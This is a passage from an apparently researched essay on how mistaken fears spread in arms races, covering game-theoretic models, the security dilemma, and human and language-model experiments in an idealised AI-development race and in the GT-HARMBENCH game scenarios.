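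Suppose there is a lowest reading at which a state would hold back. A state with exactly that reading thinks its rival's reading is as likely to be lower as higher, and a rival with a lower reading defects. The chance that the rival holds back is therefore at most 50%, less than the two thirds the state needs, so it defects too. The same argument rules out every other possible lowest reading, so no state ever holds back. This is true however accurate the readings are. Both states may be certain that they are in a trust dilemma, and that the other is certain too, and still defect because of doubts further along the chain of "it thinks that I think".

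The argument fails if the critical belief is below one half. Acharya and Ramsay give an example with a critical belief of one third, in which states with high enough readings hold back. The dividing line of one half is the test for risk dominance, and Carlsson and van Damme found that each player chooses the risk-dominant action in the game it observes. But the line is one half only if each state thinks its rival is as likely to have the lower reading as the higher one. If each state thought its rival was 70% likely to have the lower reading, restraint would collapse whenever the critical belief was above 30%.

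Risk dominance plays no such role when parties are unsure of each other's costs. If two parties have costs of 0.6 and 0.7, mutual restraint is risk-dominant. But when costs can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, both parties arm, because neither knows that the other's cost is so high.

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010), by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, applies the global-games approach to contests that unfold over time. "Strategic risk" is the danger a party faces because it can't be sure what its rival will do. Acharya and Ramsay credit the paper with showing an important link between this risk and whether cooperation is possible. Doubts about a rival can therefore still matter in a long contest.

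### Whether talk can stop the spread

Baliga and Sjöström also asked whether the parties could avoid a race by talking first. They studied what game theorists call cheap talk, statements that anyone can make freely and that bind nobody, and they included arms control treaties that no authority enforces. Such talk seems useless because every party wants its rival not to arm, whatever it plans to do itself. If all parties sent the same reassuring message, nobody would learn anything from it.

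But parties can have reasons to send different messages. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, each party says "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to arm. Parties with the lowest costs of arming, including the committed racers, are "very tough". Those with somewhat higher costs are "fairly tough", and those with the highest costs are "peaceable".

| | Very tough rival (says Dove) | Fairly tough rival (says Hawk) | Peaceable rival (says Dove) |
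| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Very tough party (says Dove)** | both arm | both arm | only the party arms |
| **Fairly tough party (says Hawk)** | both arm | neither arms | both arm |
| **Peaceable party (says Dove)** | only the rival arms | both arm | neither arms |

A fairly tough party cares most about matching what its rival does. It says Hawk because that way it always knows what the rival will do. A very tough party says Dove in the hope of catching a peaceable rival unarmed. A peaceable party says Dove because saying Hawk would draw it into more races. When both sides say Dove, neither can be fairly tough. This leaves a gap in the range of possible costs between the very tough parties and the peaceable ones, and fear of the very tough isn't strong enough to spread across it.

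In the example with costs from 0 to 0.9, the equations for this equilibrium imply that 26% of parties are very tough, 13% are fairly tough and 61% are peaceable. Neither side arms in 39% of pairs, only one arms in 32%, and both arm in 29%. Without talk, both arm in every pair. If µ is 0.001 instead of 0.05, neither side arms in 82% of pairs. Baliga and Sjöström prove that as µ approaches zero, so does the chance that anyone arms.

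In this equilibrium, with µ at 0.05, a peaceable party that has exchanged Dove messages with its rival still faces a 30% chance that the rival will arm. No form of cheap talk can remove this risk, because a committed racer never gains by revealing itself. Baliga and Sjöström see Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as an insincere Dove message. Talk may also achieve nothing, because there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and arms.

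Acharya and Ramsay reach much more pessimistic results for states that are unsure about military technology. If only one state can speak, and it has a finite number of possible messages, talk changes nothing. They prove that talk also fails if both states can speak, each has only two possible messages, and the critical belief is above seven eighths. Their proof doesn't cover the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, where the critical belief is two thirds, and they leave open whether a richer exchange could work. Talk is hard to make credible because a state planning to defect will copy whatever message persuades its rival to hold back. No state in their model has a reason to admit that it is tough, as a fairly tough party does.

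Whether talk helps therefore depends on what the parties are unsure about. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) distinguishes mistrust, which is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, which is imperfect observation of its actions, and misunderstanding, which is uncertainty about what each side believes about the other's beliefs. Talk can reduce mistrust if committed racers are rare. It is much less likely to help with the misunderstanding in Acharya and Ramsay's model, and it can't repair a faulty warning system.

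In Trager's model (2010, *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*), a threatened state can back down, arm, seek allies or strike first, and an adversary's words alone can affect how others perceive its intentions. All these results are theoretical. Yoder and Haynes (2020) note in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that there is little empirical work on how states reassure one another.

### Third parties who provoke conflict

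Talk can also make a race more likely if it comes from someone who wants one. Schelling noted that a mischievous third party might start a war between two others with an attack that either could blame on the other. In a subtler model, which *The Hobbesian Trap* describes and Baliga and Sjöström published in full in 2012, the third party only speaks. An extremist in country A wants A to arm, and everyone knows this. The extremist also knows A's cost of arming, which B doesn't. Baliga and Sjöström give Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000 as an example of such a provocation.

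The extremist would rather B stayed unarmed, so he provokes B only when this will cause A to arm. If A's choice would be the same either way, a provocation would only make B more hostile. B therefore knows that a provocation means A will arm, and B arms too unless its cost of arming is so high that it never would. With costs from 0 to 1.2, B arms 83% of the time after a provocation.

The extremist does harm even when he says nothing provocative. His silence may mean that A is already so hawkish that it needs no provoking, and this frightens B. In the same example, when he chooses to stay silent, A arms if its cost is in the lowest 45% of the range, and B arms if its cost is in the lowest 52%. Without an extremist, both figures would be 20%. Neither country can solve the problem by ignoring him, because each expects the other to respond to what he says. Baliga and Sjöström don't know how far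 the two countries could undo the damage by talking to each other.

Domestic politics can also help fear spread. In a model that Baliga and Sjöström developed with David Lucca, some leaders lose power only if they hold back while the rival arms. These leaders risk their jobs as well as their country's security by holding back, so a smaller doubt about the rival is enough to make them arm. Conflict is more likely under such a leader than under either a dictator who can ignore public opinion or a leader who needs the typical voter's support. The typical voter punishes aggression towards a peaceful rival as well as weakness towards an aggressive one.

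## Why acting on suspicion hides the evidence against it

The fears that Schelling, Baliga and Sjöström analysed arise before anyone has acted. Once rivals start to arm or hold back, they can watch each other. But watching often fails to correct a mistaken fear, because a party that acts on its fear changes the behaviour it is watching.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no common authority have to worry about attack, so each acquires power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst too. The cycle can start even if no group wants to conquer another.

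The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament in *History and Human Relations* (1951), though he was more interested in why the people caught in it fail to see it. A government knows that its own intentions are harmless, but forgets that its rival can't see them and has to judge it by its weapons.

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* uses Britain between the world wars as an example of a country that threatened another without meaning to. Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis replies that the problem was the consequences of British policy, not Britain's wishes. Britain had long needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

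### Two explanations of a hostile reply

Jervis set out what he called the spiral model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In this model, a state arms to defend itself and assumes its rival knows this. When the rival objects or arms in reply, the state concludes that the rival must be planning aggression, since an innocent country would have nothing to fear.

Jervis recounts that at a US Senate hearing on the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this reasoning, a Soviet protest against the treaty was proof of aggression, even though a frightened Soviet Union would have protested as well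 as an aggressive one.

*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, lists three explanations for such spirals. People tend to think that circumstances forced them to act aggressively and that the other side knows this. Schoolbooks leave out the harm a nation has done to others, so its citizens don't understand foreign grievances. Governments expect threats to make other states give in, but threats often make them resist.

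Acting on a false belief about a rival sometimes exposes the error. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes describes a state that bullies its rival because it thinks the rival is cowardly. When the rival stands firm, its response refutes the belief. If the state had thought the rival was hostile, the same response would have seemed to confirm that belief.

The deterrence model explains conflict the opposite way. One state makes concessions, hoping for better behaviour, but its rival takes them as a sign of weakness and demands more. The rival may then ignore a later warning that is serious, go too far, and start a war. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, conciliation is the safer policy when the spiral model applies, and threats are safer when the deterrence model does. A government that picks the wrong model therefore increases the danger.

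The two models can be tested by how a rival responds, but not every response is informative:

| Type of rival | If the state arms | If the state holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frightened | arms | reduces its arms |
| Aggressive but deterrable | backs down | exploits the restraint |
| Committed racer | arms | arms |

A rival that backs down under pressure is evidence for the deterrence model. But a frightened rival and one committed to racing both respond to an arms buildup with more arms, so a state that builds up can't tell which one it faces. It can find out only by holding back. Jervis likewise argues that a state with a suspiciously large arsenal may be merely insecure and willing to reduce it if others are conciliatory.

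Restraint doesn't always show that a rival is peaceful either, since an aggressor may hold back for a while to gain time. Leaders may also dismiss cooperative signals because they distrust the sender. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that distrust can have this effect, and that states with compatible aims often fail to cooperate because their leaders misjudge each other's motives.

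### How much a build-up reveals

Leaders in the spiral model misread one another, but Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows that a build-up can also increase the fears of rational rivals. In his model, each state is either greedy or seeks only security. It is also either trusting or fearful, depending on its own intelligence about the other side. So each state is unsure both whether its rival is greedy and whether it is afraid.

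How much a build-up should increase a state's fear depends on whether a peaceful rival would have done the same. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

odds that the rival is greedy after the build-up = odds before × (chance that a greedy rival builds ÷ chance that a peaceful rival builds).

Suppose a state thinks its rival has a 20% chance of being greedy (odds of 1 to 4), and that greedy rivals always build.

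| Chance that a peaceful rival would build | Chance that the rival is greedy, after it builds |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% |

If every peaceful rival would have built too, the build-up is no evidence that the rival is hostile, and a state that becomes more suspicious because of it is making a mistake. If some peaceful rivals would have held back, the build-up justifies more suspicion, even when this particular rival is peaceful.

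An invented example shows how such justified suspicion can become permanent. Two states decide each year whether to build. Both are peaceful, with the trust-dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 used earlier, but each initially sees a 20% chance that the other is greedy. Each then receives an intelligence report on the other. Such reports are wrong 20% of the time.

1. A state that receives a reassuring report lowers its estimate to 6%. One that receives an alarming report raises it to 50%.
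2. The reassured state expects its rival to hold back with a probability of 75%, which is above the critical belief of two thirds, so it holds back. The alarmed state puts the probability at 40%, so it builds.
3. Each state then sees what the other did. A peaceful rival builds only if it has received a false alarm, which has a 20% chance of happening, so a build-up multiplies the odds of greed by five. Restraint proves that a rival is peaceful, because greedy states always build.

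If only one of the two states received a false alarm, the fear dies out. The alarmed state builds, sees the other hold back, realises that the other is peaceful and stops. The other state's estimate rises from 6% to 24%, but that is low enough that it keeps holding back, so neither builds in the second year.

If both states received false alarms, both build, and each raises its estimate from 50% to 83%, so both build again in the second year. Neither learns anything from this second build-up, because a peaceful rival that had seen the first one would also have built again. Each state's estimate stays at 83% for as long as the race lasts, although both are peaceful and neither has reasoned incorrectly.

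Kydd also finds that a state can signal that it is peaceful by not building arms, and that weak states and those that would suffer most from a race or a war are especially likely to do so. Whether fear dies out may also depend on whether the two sides have the same information. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that the two sides eventually cooperate if misperceptions of what each side did are public, but end up in conflict if they are private.

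### Whether weapons show what a rival wants

In Kydd's model a state can only build or not build, whereas real governments also choose what to build. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether weapons for one differ from weapons for the other.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to protect one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can offset its rival's build-up with a smaller one. If each reply is 60% as large as the move that prompted it, an initial increase of $100 million leads to replies of $60 million, $36 million and so on, and the race slows to a stop. If each reply must be 10% larger than the move before it, the race accelerates.

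When the weapons also differ, a peaceful state can protect itself without buying what an aggressor would need. A rival's purchases then become informative. Jervis combined the two conditions into four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Weapons look alike** | Peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and races are likely. | The kind of weapon reveals little, but very high spending is some evidence of aggression. |
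| **Weapons differ** | Offensive weapons give warning, unless attack is so much easier that peaceful states want them too. | Aggressors give themselves away, and peaceful states can be secure together. |

Few weapons are clearly offensive or clearly defensive. Fixed guns and forts can't occupy a neighbour's land, and Russia's unusually wide railway gauge made invasion harder in both directions. But Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look just as defensive. Aggressors also want protection, and Jervis notes that Hitler built a line of forts just as France did. Buying defensive weapons is therefore weak evidence of peaceful intentions, and stronger evidence is going without offensive weapons, which an aggressor can't do for long.

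Leaders' beliefs about technology can matter as much as the technology itself. Jervis argues that trenches and machine guns had already given defence the advantage before 1914, but governments thought attack was easier and armed accordingly. The forum post *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* applies his scheme to AI, treating capabilities work as attack and safety work as defence. Its author thinks AI is in the most dangerous of Jervis's four situations, partly because very similar methods and experiments can serve both purposes. If so, rivals can learn little about a laboratory's priorities from its research.

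### Beliefs that experience never tests

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine formalized self-confirming beliefs in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In such an equilibrium, each party chooses its best response to its beliefs about the others, but it may be wrong about what they would do in situations that never arise. In an ordinary equilibrium, it would be right about those situations too.

Suppose A moves first each year and B replies after seeing A's move. Each gets 4 if both hold back, 3 for defecting alone, 2 if both defect and 0 for holding back alone, so B does best by matching A. A is certain that B would answer defection with defection, but wrongly thinks there is only a 40% chance that B would answer restraint with restraint. A expects an average of 1.6 from holding back and 2 from defecting, so it defects every year, and so does B. Each gets two points a year less than if both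 held back. A predicts B's response to defection correctly every time, but because it never holds back, it never sees evidence that B would do the same.

A could find out by holding back once. Assume that B would respond to restraint in the same way each time, and that there is always an 80% chance of another year. If A always defects, it gets an average total of 10. If it tries restraint and continues only if B reciprocates, it averages 20 if B does and 8 if B doesn't. Given A's estimate of a 40% chance that B will reciprocate, the overall average is 12.8, so the experiment is worthwhile, as it would be for any estimate above one in six.

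The test stops being worthwhile if being exploited does enough damage. If S, the payoff for holding back alone, falls from 0 to −8, a failed test reduces A's total to 0, and A's average total from testing is only 8. A then defects every year and never learns that B would have cooperated. False suspicion is therefore hardest to dislodge when a single betrayal would do great damage. One remedy Jervis discusses is to divide a large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other cooperated and loses little if it didn't.

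### Players who take everyone for a competitor

The psychologists Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski reported a similar pattern in people in *Social Interaction Basis of Cooperators' and Competitors' Beliefs About Others* (1970). They asked people whether their aim was cooperative or competitive, paired them in different combinations to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and had them judge their partners' aims. Cooperative players who met a competitive partner soon began to defect as well. Competitive players often took these partners to be competitive by nature, while cooperative players judged their partners more accurately.

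Kelley and Stahelski used this to explain why competitive people expect nearly everyone to be competitive, while cooperative people expect to meet both kinds. In a population where half the people cooperate with anyone who cooperates and the other half always defect, someone who starts by cooperating and meets twenty people will find about ten of each kind. Someone who always defects will see all twenty defecting after the opening moves.

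The experiment is better evidence for how competitive players affect and misjudge their partners than for where their general view of people comes from. Players chose their own aims, so the competitive ones may have had a low opinion of others to begin with, or assumed that others were like themselves. The game also had only two moves, so a cooperative player who wanted to avoid being exploited had to make the same move as a player who wanted to exploit others, much as a frightened state may have to buy the same weapons as an aggressor.

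### When the suspicion is accurate

Some rivals really are aggressive. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather reciprocate cooperation than exploit it. He concludes that two peaceful states can end up in a spiral, but that most spirals probably involve at least one state that isn't peaceful. In his reading of the early Cold War, the United States was trustworthy and the Soviet Union was not.

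The example with intelligence reports supports the same conclusion. If each state has a 20% chance of being greedy, both build in the first year in 32% of pairs, and 92% of those pairs include at least one greedy state. A peaceful state builds in the first year only after an alarming report, so two peaceful states both build only if both reports are wrong, which has a 4% chance. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, 89% of the racing pairs in the example with costs from 0 to 0.9 contained no committed racer. Aggressors were rarer there, and no state had intelligence about its particular rival, so fear spread to everyone.

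Taking the security dilemma seriously can also lead to mistakes. Jervis argues that British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes suggest that threats are safest against a rival that knows it is the aggressor, since it will take any concession as weakness. Concessions are also riskier when the rival is strong, its demands are illegitimate, or its gains would help it take more.

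Trust does at least expose an aggressor eventually. In the same example, suppose a state believes a reassuring but false report about a greedy rival. It holds back for two years, and the rival builds in both. Its restraint in the first year would have calmed a frightened rival, so the second build-up proves that this one is greedy. By then, the rival has exploited it for two years. Jervis's comparison of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars suggests which states can safely wait for such proof. Britain, an island, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear and still stop it. Austria had strong neighbours on its borders and would already have been in grave danger by the time it was sure.

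## Experiments with people and with AI models

In a laboratory, experimenters can change what players expect of one another without changing their payoffs, which nobody can do with governments. Few experiments on racing change expectations in this way. Most change the payoffs or the number of players, or simply record what people did, so they are indirect evidence on the second fact of the four-part test, that the expectation itself led a party to defect.

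### Striking first out of fear

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes an experiment with a game in which nobody can profit by attacking. Two players each have a red button. *What Lies Beneath*, Hey Sigmund's popular summary of the study, gives the payoffs. If neither player presses, each gets 1,500 points. A player who presses loses 100 points, while the opponent loses 1,000 and can no longer press. A significant proportion of players pressed anyway. According to the summary, most did so when they thought their opponent could attack.

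A player who is sure of pressing first gets 1,400 points. Waiting gives 1,500 if the opponent never presses and 500 if the opponent does. The critical belief is therefore 90%, meaning that waiting is the better choice only for a player who is more than 90% sure the opponent will never press. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the experiment, calls staying passive clearly better without this condition. If more than one stranger in ten would press, a player who presses out of fear has judged the odds correctly, although those strangers may be pressing only out of fear too.

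Some players might press the button out of spite, since the victim of an attack loses ten times as much as the attacker. Researchers can check for this by giving only one player a button. That player has nothing to fear, so an attack would have to come from another motive. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) used the same kind of game with 176 participants and confirmed that fear promoted attacks and spite did not. Disabling one button is close to a direct test of belief, because it removes the expected attack and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. In both studies, the experimenters set up arbitrary groups, and players attacked members of their own group as often as members of another, so this kind of fear doesn't seem to need a history of hostility.

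However, the button game can't show a self-fulfilling expectation. The victim's button stops working, so the victim can't respond, and the fourth fact of the test is missing.

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) tests a similar choice in a longer contest. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can't strike back. The researchers used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. The players feared a kind of opponent that the experiment did not find, which is closer to Merton's false belief than to Baliga and Sjöström's model, where fear spreads from a few committed racers who do exist.

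Results for groups are less consistent. In *What Makes People Go to War?* (2016), Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk concluded that people will harm another group to defend their own, both in retaliation and pre-emptively. In *Preemptive Strikes or not* (2023), Song describes three experiments with a group version of the button game. Although players facing a possible attack in the first experiment felt intense fear, they also felt intense hope, and their rate of striking first did not change.

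### Trust in pairs and in large groups

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested a trust dilemma with many players in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. The player's pay in dollars is

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each player gets $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1. A player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 gets only $0.10. Nobody gains by undercutting the group, so a player's only reason to pick a low number is that they expect someone else to.

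If players consider only 7 and 1, picking 7 pays more when the chance that all the others pick 7 is above one half. A player in a pair therefore needs to be just over 50% sure that the other will pick 7, while a player in a group of fifteen, whose members choose independently, needs to be about 95% sure that each of the other fourteen will.

In groups of 14 to 16 people, almost nobody picked 1 in the first round, but within a few rounds the lowest number in every group had fallen to 1. Players who saw a low minimum expected another and lowered their own numbers, which helped produce the low minimum they expected. But when the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7.

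Besides size, the two settings differed in how much players could influence each other. A player with a lasting partner can pick 7, lose a little and wait for the partner to follow. Players who met a new partner each round coordinated less reliably, so this influence probably explains part of the pairs' success. The experiment also varied the number of players rather than their beliefs, so it is good evidence that a large group needs more trust but weaker evidence about what any individual expected.

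### What people expect in repeated games

Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter measured expectations directly in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* (2010). Their 140 participants played a four-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a common project, which paid every member of the group 0.4 tokens for each token invested. Each token contributed left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off but the group as a whole better off.

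Participants first stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. This comes close to changing a person's belief about the others while keeping the person and the payoffs the same. A little over half gave more when others gave more, and roughly a quarter gave nothing regardless of what the others did. So for many people, expectations affect how much they give, even in a game where a purely selfish player would ignore them.

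The participants then played ten rounds with changing partners and reported in each round what they expected the others to give. Contributions fell, partly because of free riders and partly because conditional cooperators tended to give a little less than they expected from others. The others saw this, expected less and gave less in turn. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that contributions would decline even without free riders. Reassuring the conditional cooperators would have raised their contributions for a while, but it would not have stopped the decline.

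Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette's *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018) surveys experiments on prisoner's dilemmas in which another round is always possible. Cooperation becomes more common as another round becomes more likely, but the existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't ensure that people cooperate. They cooperate most when the critical belief is low, meaning that conditional restraint is worthwhile even against a partner who may well defect. Many players follow strategies like tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Most of these experiments varied payoffs and the chance of another round, so beliefs are mainly used to explain the results.

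### An AI race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people to act as companies competing for technological supremacy. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. In each round, two anonymous players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The players then saw each other's choice, position, earnings and accumulated risk.

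The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player in front won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Winners, but not losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. For example, a winner who played Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60% treatment faced a 30% risk.

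Without the prize and the risk, the game is a deadlock. In each round, a player gets 2.4 points for playing Unsafe against a Safe rival, 2 if both play Unsafe, 1 if both play Safe, and 0.6 for playing Safe against an Unsafe rival. Two Unsafe players do better than two Safe ones, so even players who trust each other have no reason to play Safe. The setback risk changes this because it applies to the total earnings of a player who wins or ties. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the following average totals for a player who always makes the same choice.

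| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe alone | Unsafe alone | Both Unsafe | Game | Critical belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | deadlock | none |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | trust dilemma | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | trust dilemma | 3% |

Mutual Safe play becomes better than mutual Unsafe play once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. From there to about 51% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and from about 52% to 92% it is a trust dilemma. If participants had reasoned this way, raising the maximum from 60% to 90% should have made restraint much easier, because the confidence a player needs that the rival will play Safe falls from 68% to 3%.

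It made no difference. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% treatment and 56% of the time in each of the other two. (One figure caption reverses the difference, but the paper's summary statistics match these numbers.) The researchers had registered the comparison between 60% and 90% in advance. Their prediction that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they played Unsafe also failed.

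One explanation is that players could do more than always play Safe or always play Unsafe. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that move carries a risk of only 10% and brings an average of about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. So even where the table shows a trust dilemma, a player who trusted the rival completely would still have had a strong reason to defect once out of greed, unless they feared retaliation.

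Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's last move. With these included, everyone playing Safe was an equilibrium only in the 90% treatment, and only if players were ready to retaliate. They also simulated a population in which strategies with higher payoffs spread more easily. The simulation matched the participants' behaviour best when this advantage was almost zero, which suggests that much of that behaviour was noise.

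### Expecting defection or falling behind

The researchers chose the remaining analyses after seeing the data. The clearest finding from these is that players tended to follow their rivals. In a regression that also accounted for position in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival had played Unsafe. The size of this association depends on the method. For players who had just played Safe themselves, the odds were 1.8 times as high in the fullest version of that regression. They were 1.3 times as high in a model that let each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, and that difference might have been due to chance.

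The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first move. Among players who had just played Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to play it again. Falling behind may lead a cautious player to take risks, but the data don't support this as a general rule.

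The experiment also doesn't separate the expectation of defection from other explanations for unsafe play. When a rival plays Unsafe, a player has reason to expect it again, may want to retaliate, and loses ground in the race. The regression can hold the players' positions constant, but it can't distinguish expectation from retaliation. Participants explained what they had expected only in a free-text question after the race, when they already knew how the rival had behaved. The experimenters also didn't assign the rival's moves at random, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the associations as causal.

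The first move is the only one that can't be a response to the rival. People who opened with Unsafe also played it somewhat more often later. They may have expected the rival to play Unsafe, or they may have hoped to get ahead of a rival who played Safe. Like the competitive players in Kelley and Stahelski's study, they would then have met more defection, partly because they provoked it. A better test would truthfully tell some players that most earlier participants had opened with Safe, and change nothing else.

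### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI language models play this race against copies of themselves in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The table compares seven models with the human participants. A statistical model predicts each player's next choice from five facts about the race, and the last column gives the share of that prediction based on the rival's last move.

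| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 | Weight of the rival's last move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Humans | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did but hardly responded to its rival. Claude Opus 5's 43% is misleading because the model played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never at 90%. Its copy did the same, so the rival's last move only indicated which treatment they were in. Claude Opus 5's choices tracked the payoffs far more closely than people's did. Claude Sonnet 5 is the only model whose play varied with its rival's as much as people's did, but this too is a correlation, not a measure of what the model expected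 its rival to do.

The models' choices depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Pham and colleagues gave some of them descriptions of an executive's attitude to risk, at six levels. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, a measured taste for gambling was almost unrelated to Unsafe play.

Races among three, four and five copies showed no consistent effect of group size. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so this is a much weaker test of group size than Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's experiment. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it led (20%). With the boldest descriptions, it played Unsafe more often when it led, probably because copies that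 took more risks had pulled ahead.

Some models may not have understood the game. When researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The newer models may not have been equally confused, but these results show that a sensible-looking series of moves is poor evidence of strategic reasoning.

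### Telling a model what its rival will do

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,535 scenarios, most with high stakes. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks, and each has the structure of a known game. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. The models made each choice once, without seeing the rival's. The table shows how often they chose the action that was best for both sides together, which in the two games shown means holding back.

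| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% |
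| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B came closest to playing like trusting but self-interested parties, which would defect in the prisoner's dilemma and hold back in the trust dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 held back more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the trust dilemma, even though greed is an additional reason to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Fear of the rival can't explain that difference, so these models were probably responding to something else in the stories. When the researchers removed the stories and gave only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, models defected about 91% of the time.

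The researchers also told six of the models about ways to reach agreement, including messages, contracts and a trusted mediator. The mediator, who privately recommended an action to each side, raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points. In games of chicken, however, the share of games that ended in a collision rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models often drove straight on when told that the other party would swerve.

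This experiment comes closest of these to inducing a belief about a rival and observing its effect, although the added text also changed the description of the game. The models responded as game theory predicts for chicken, where the best reply to a driver who will swerve is to keep going. Because both sides reasoned this way, the expectation that the other would swerve was self-defeating. In a trust dilemma, the same reassurance would be a reason to hold back.

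### From anonymous players to governments and companies

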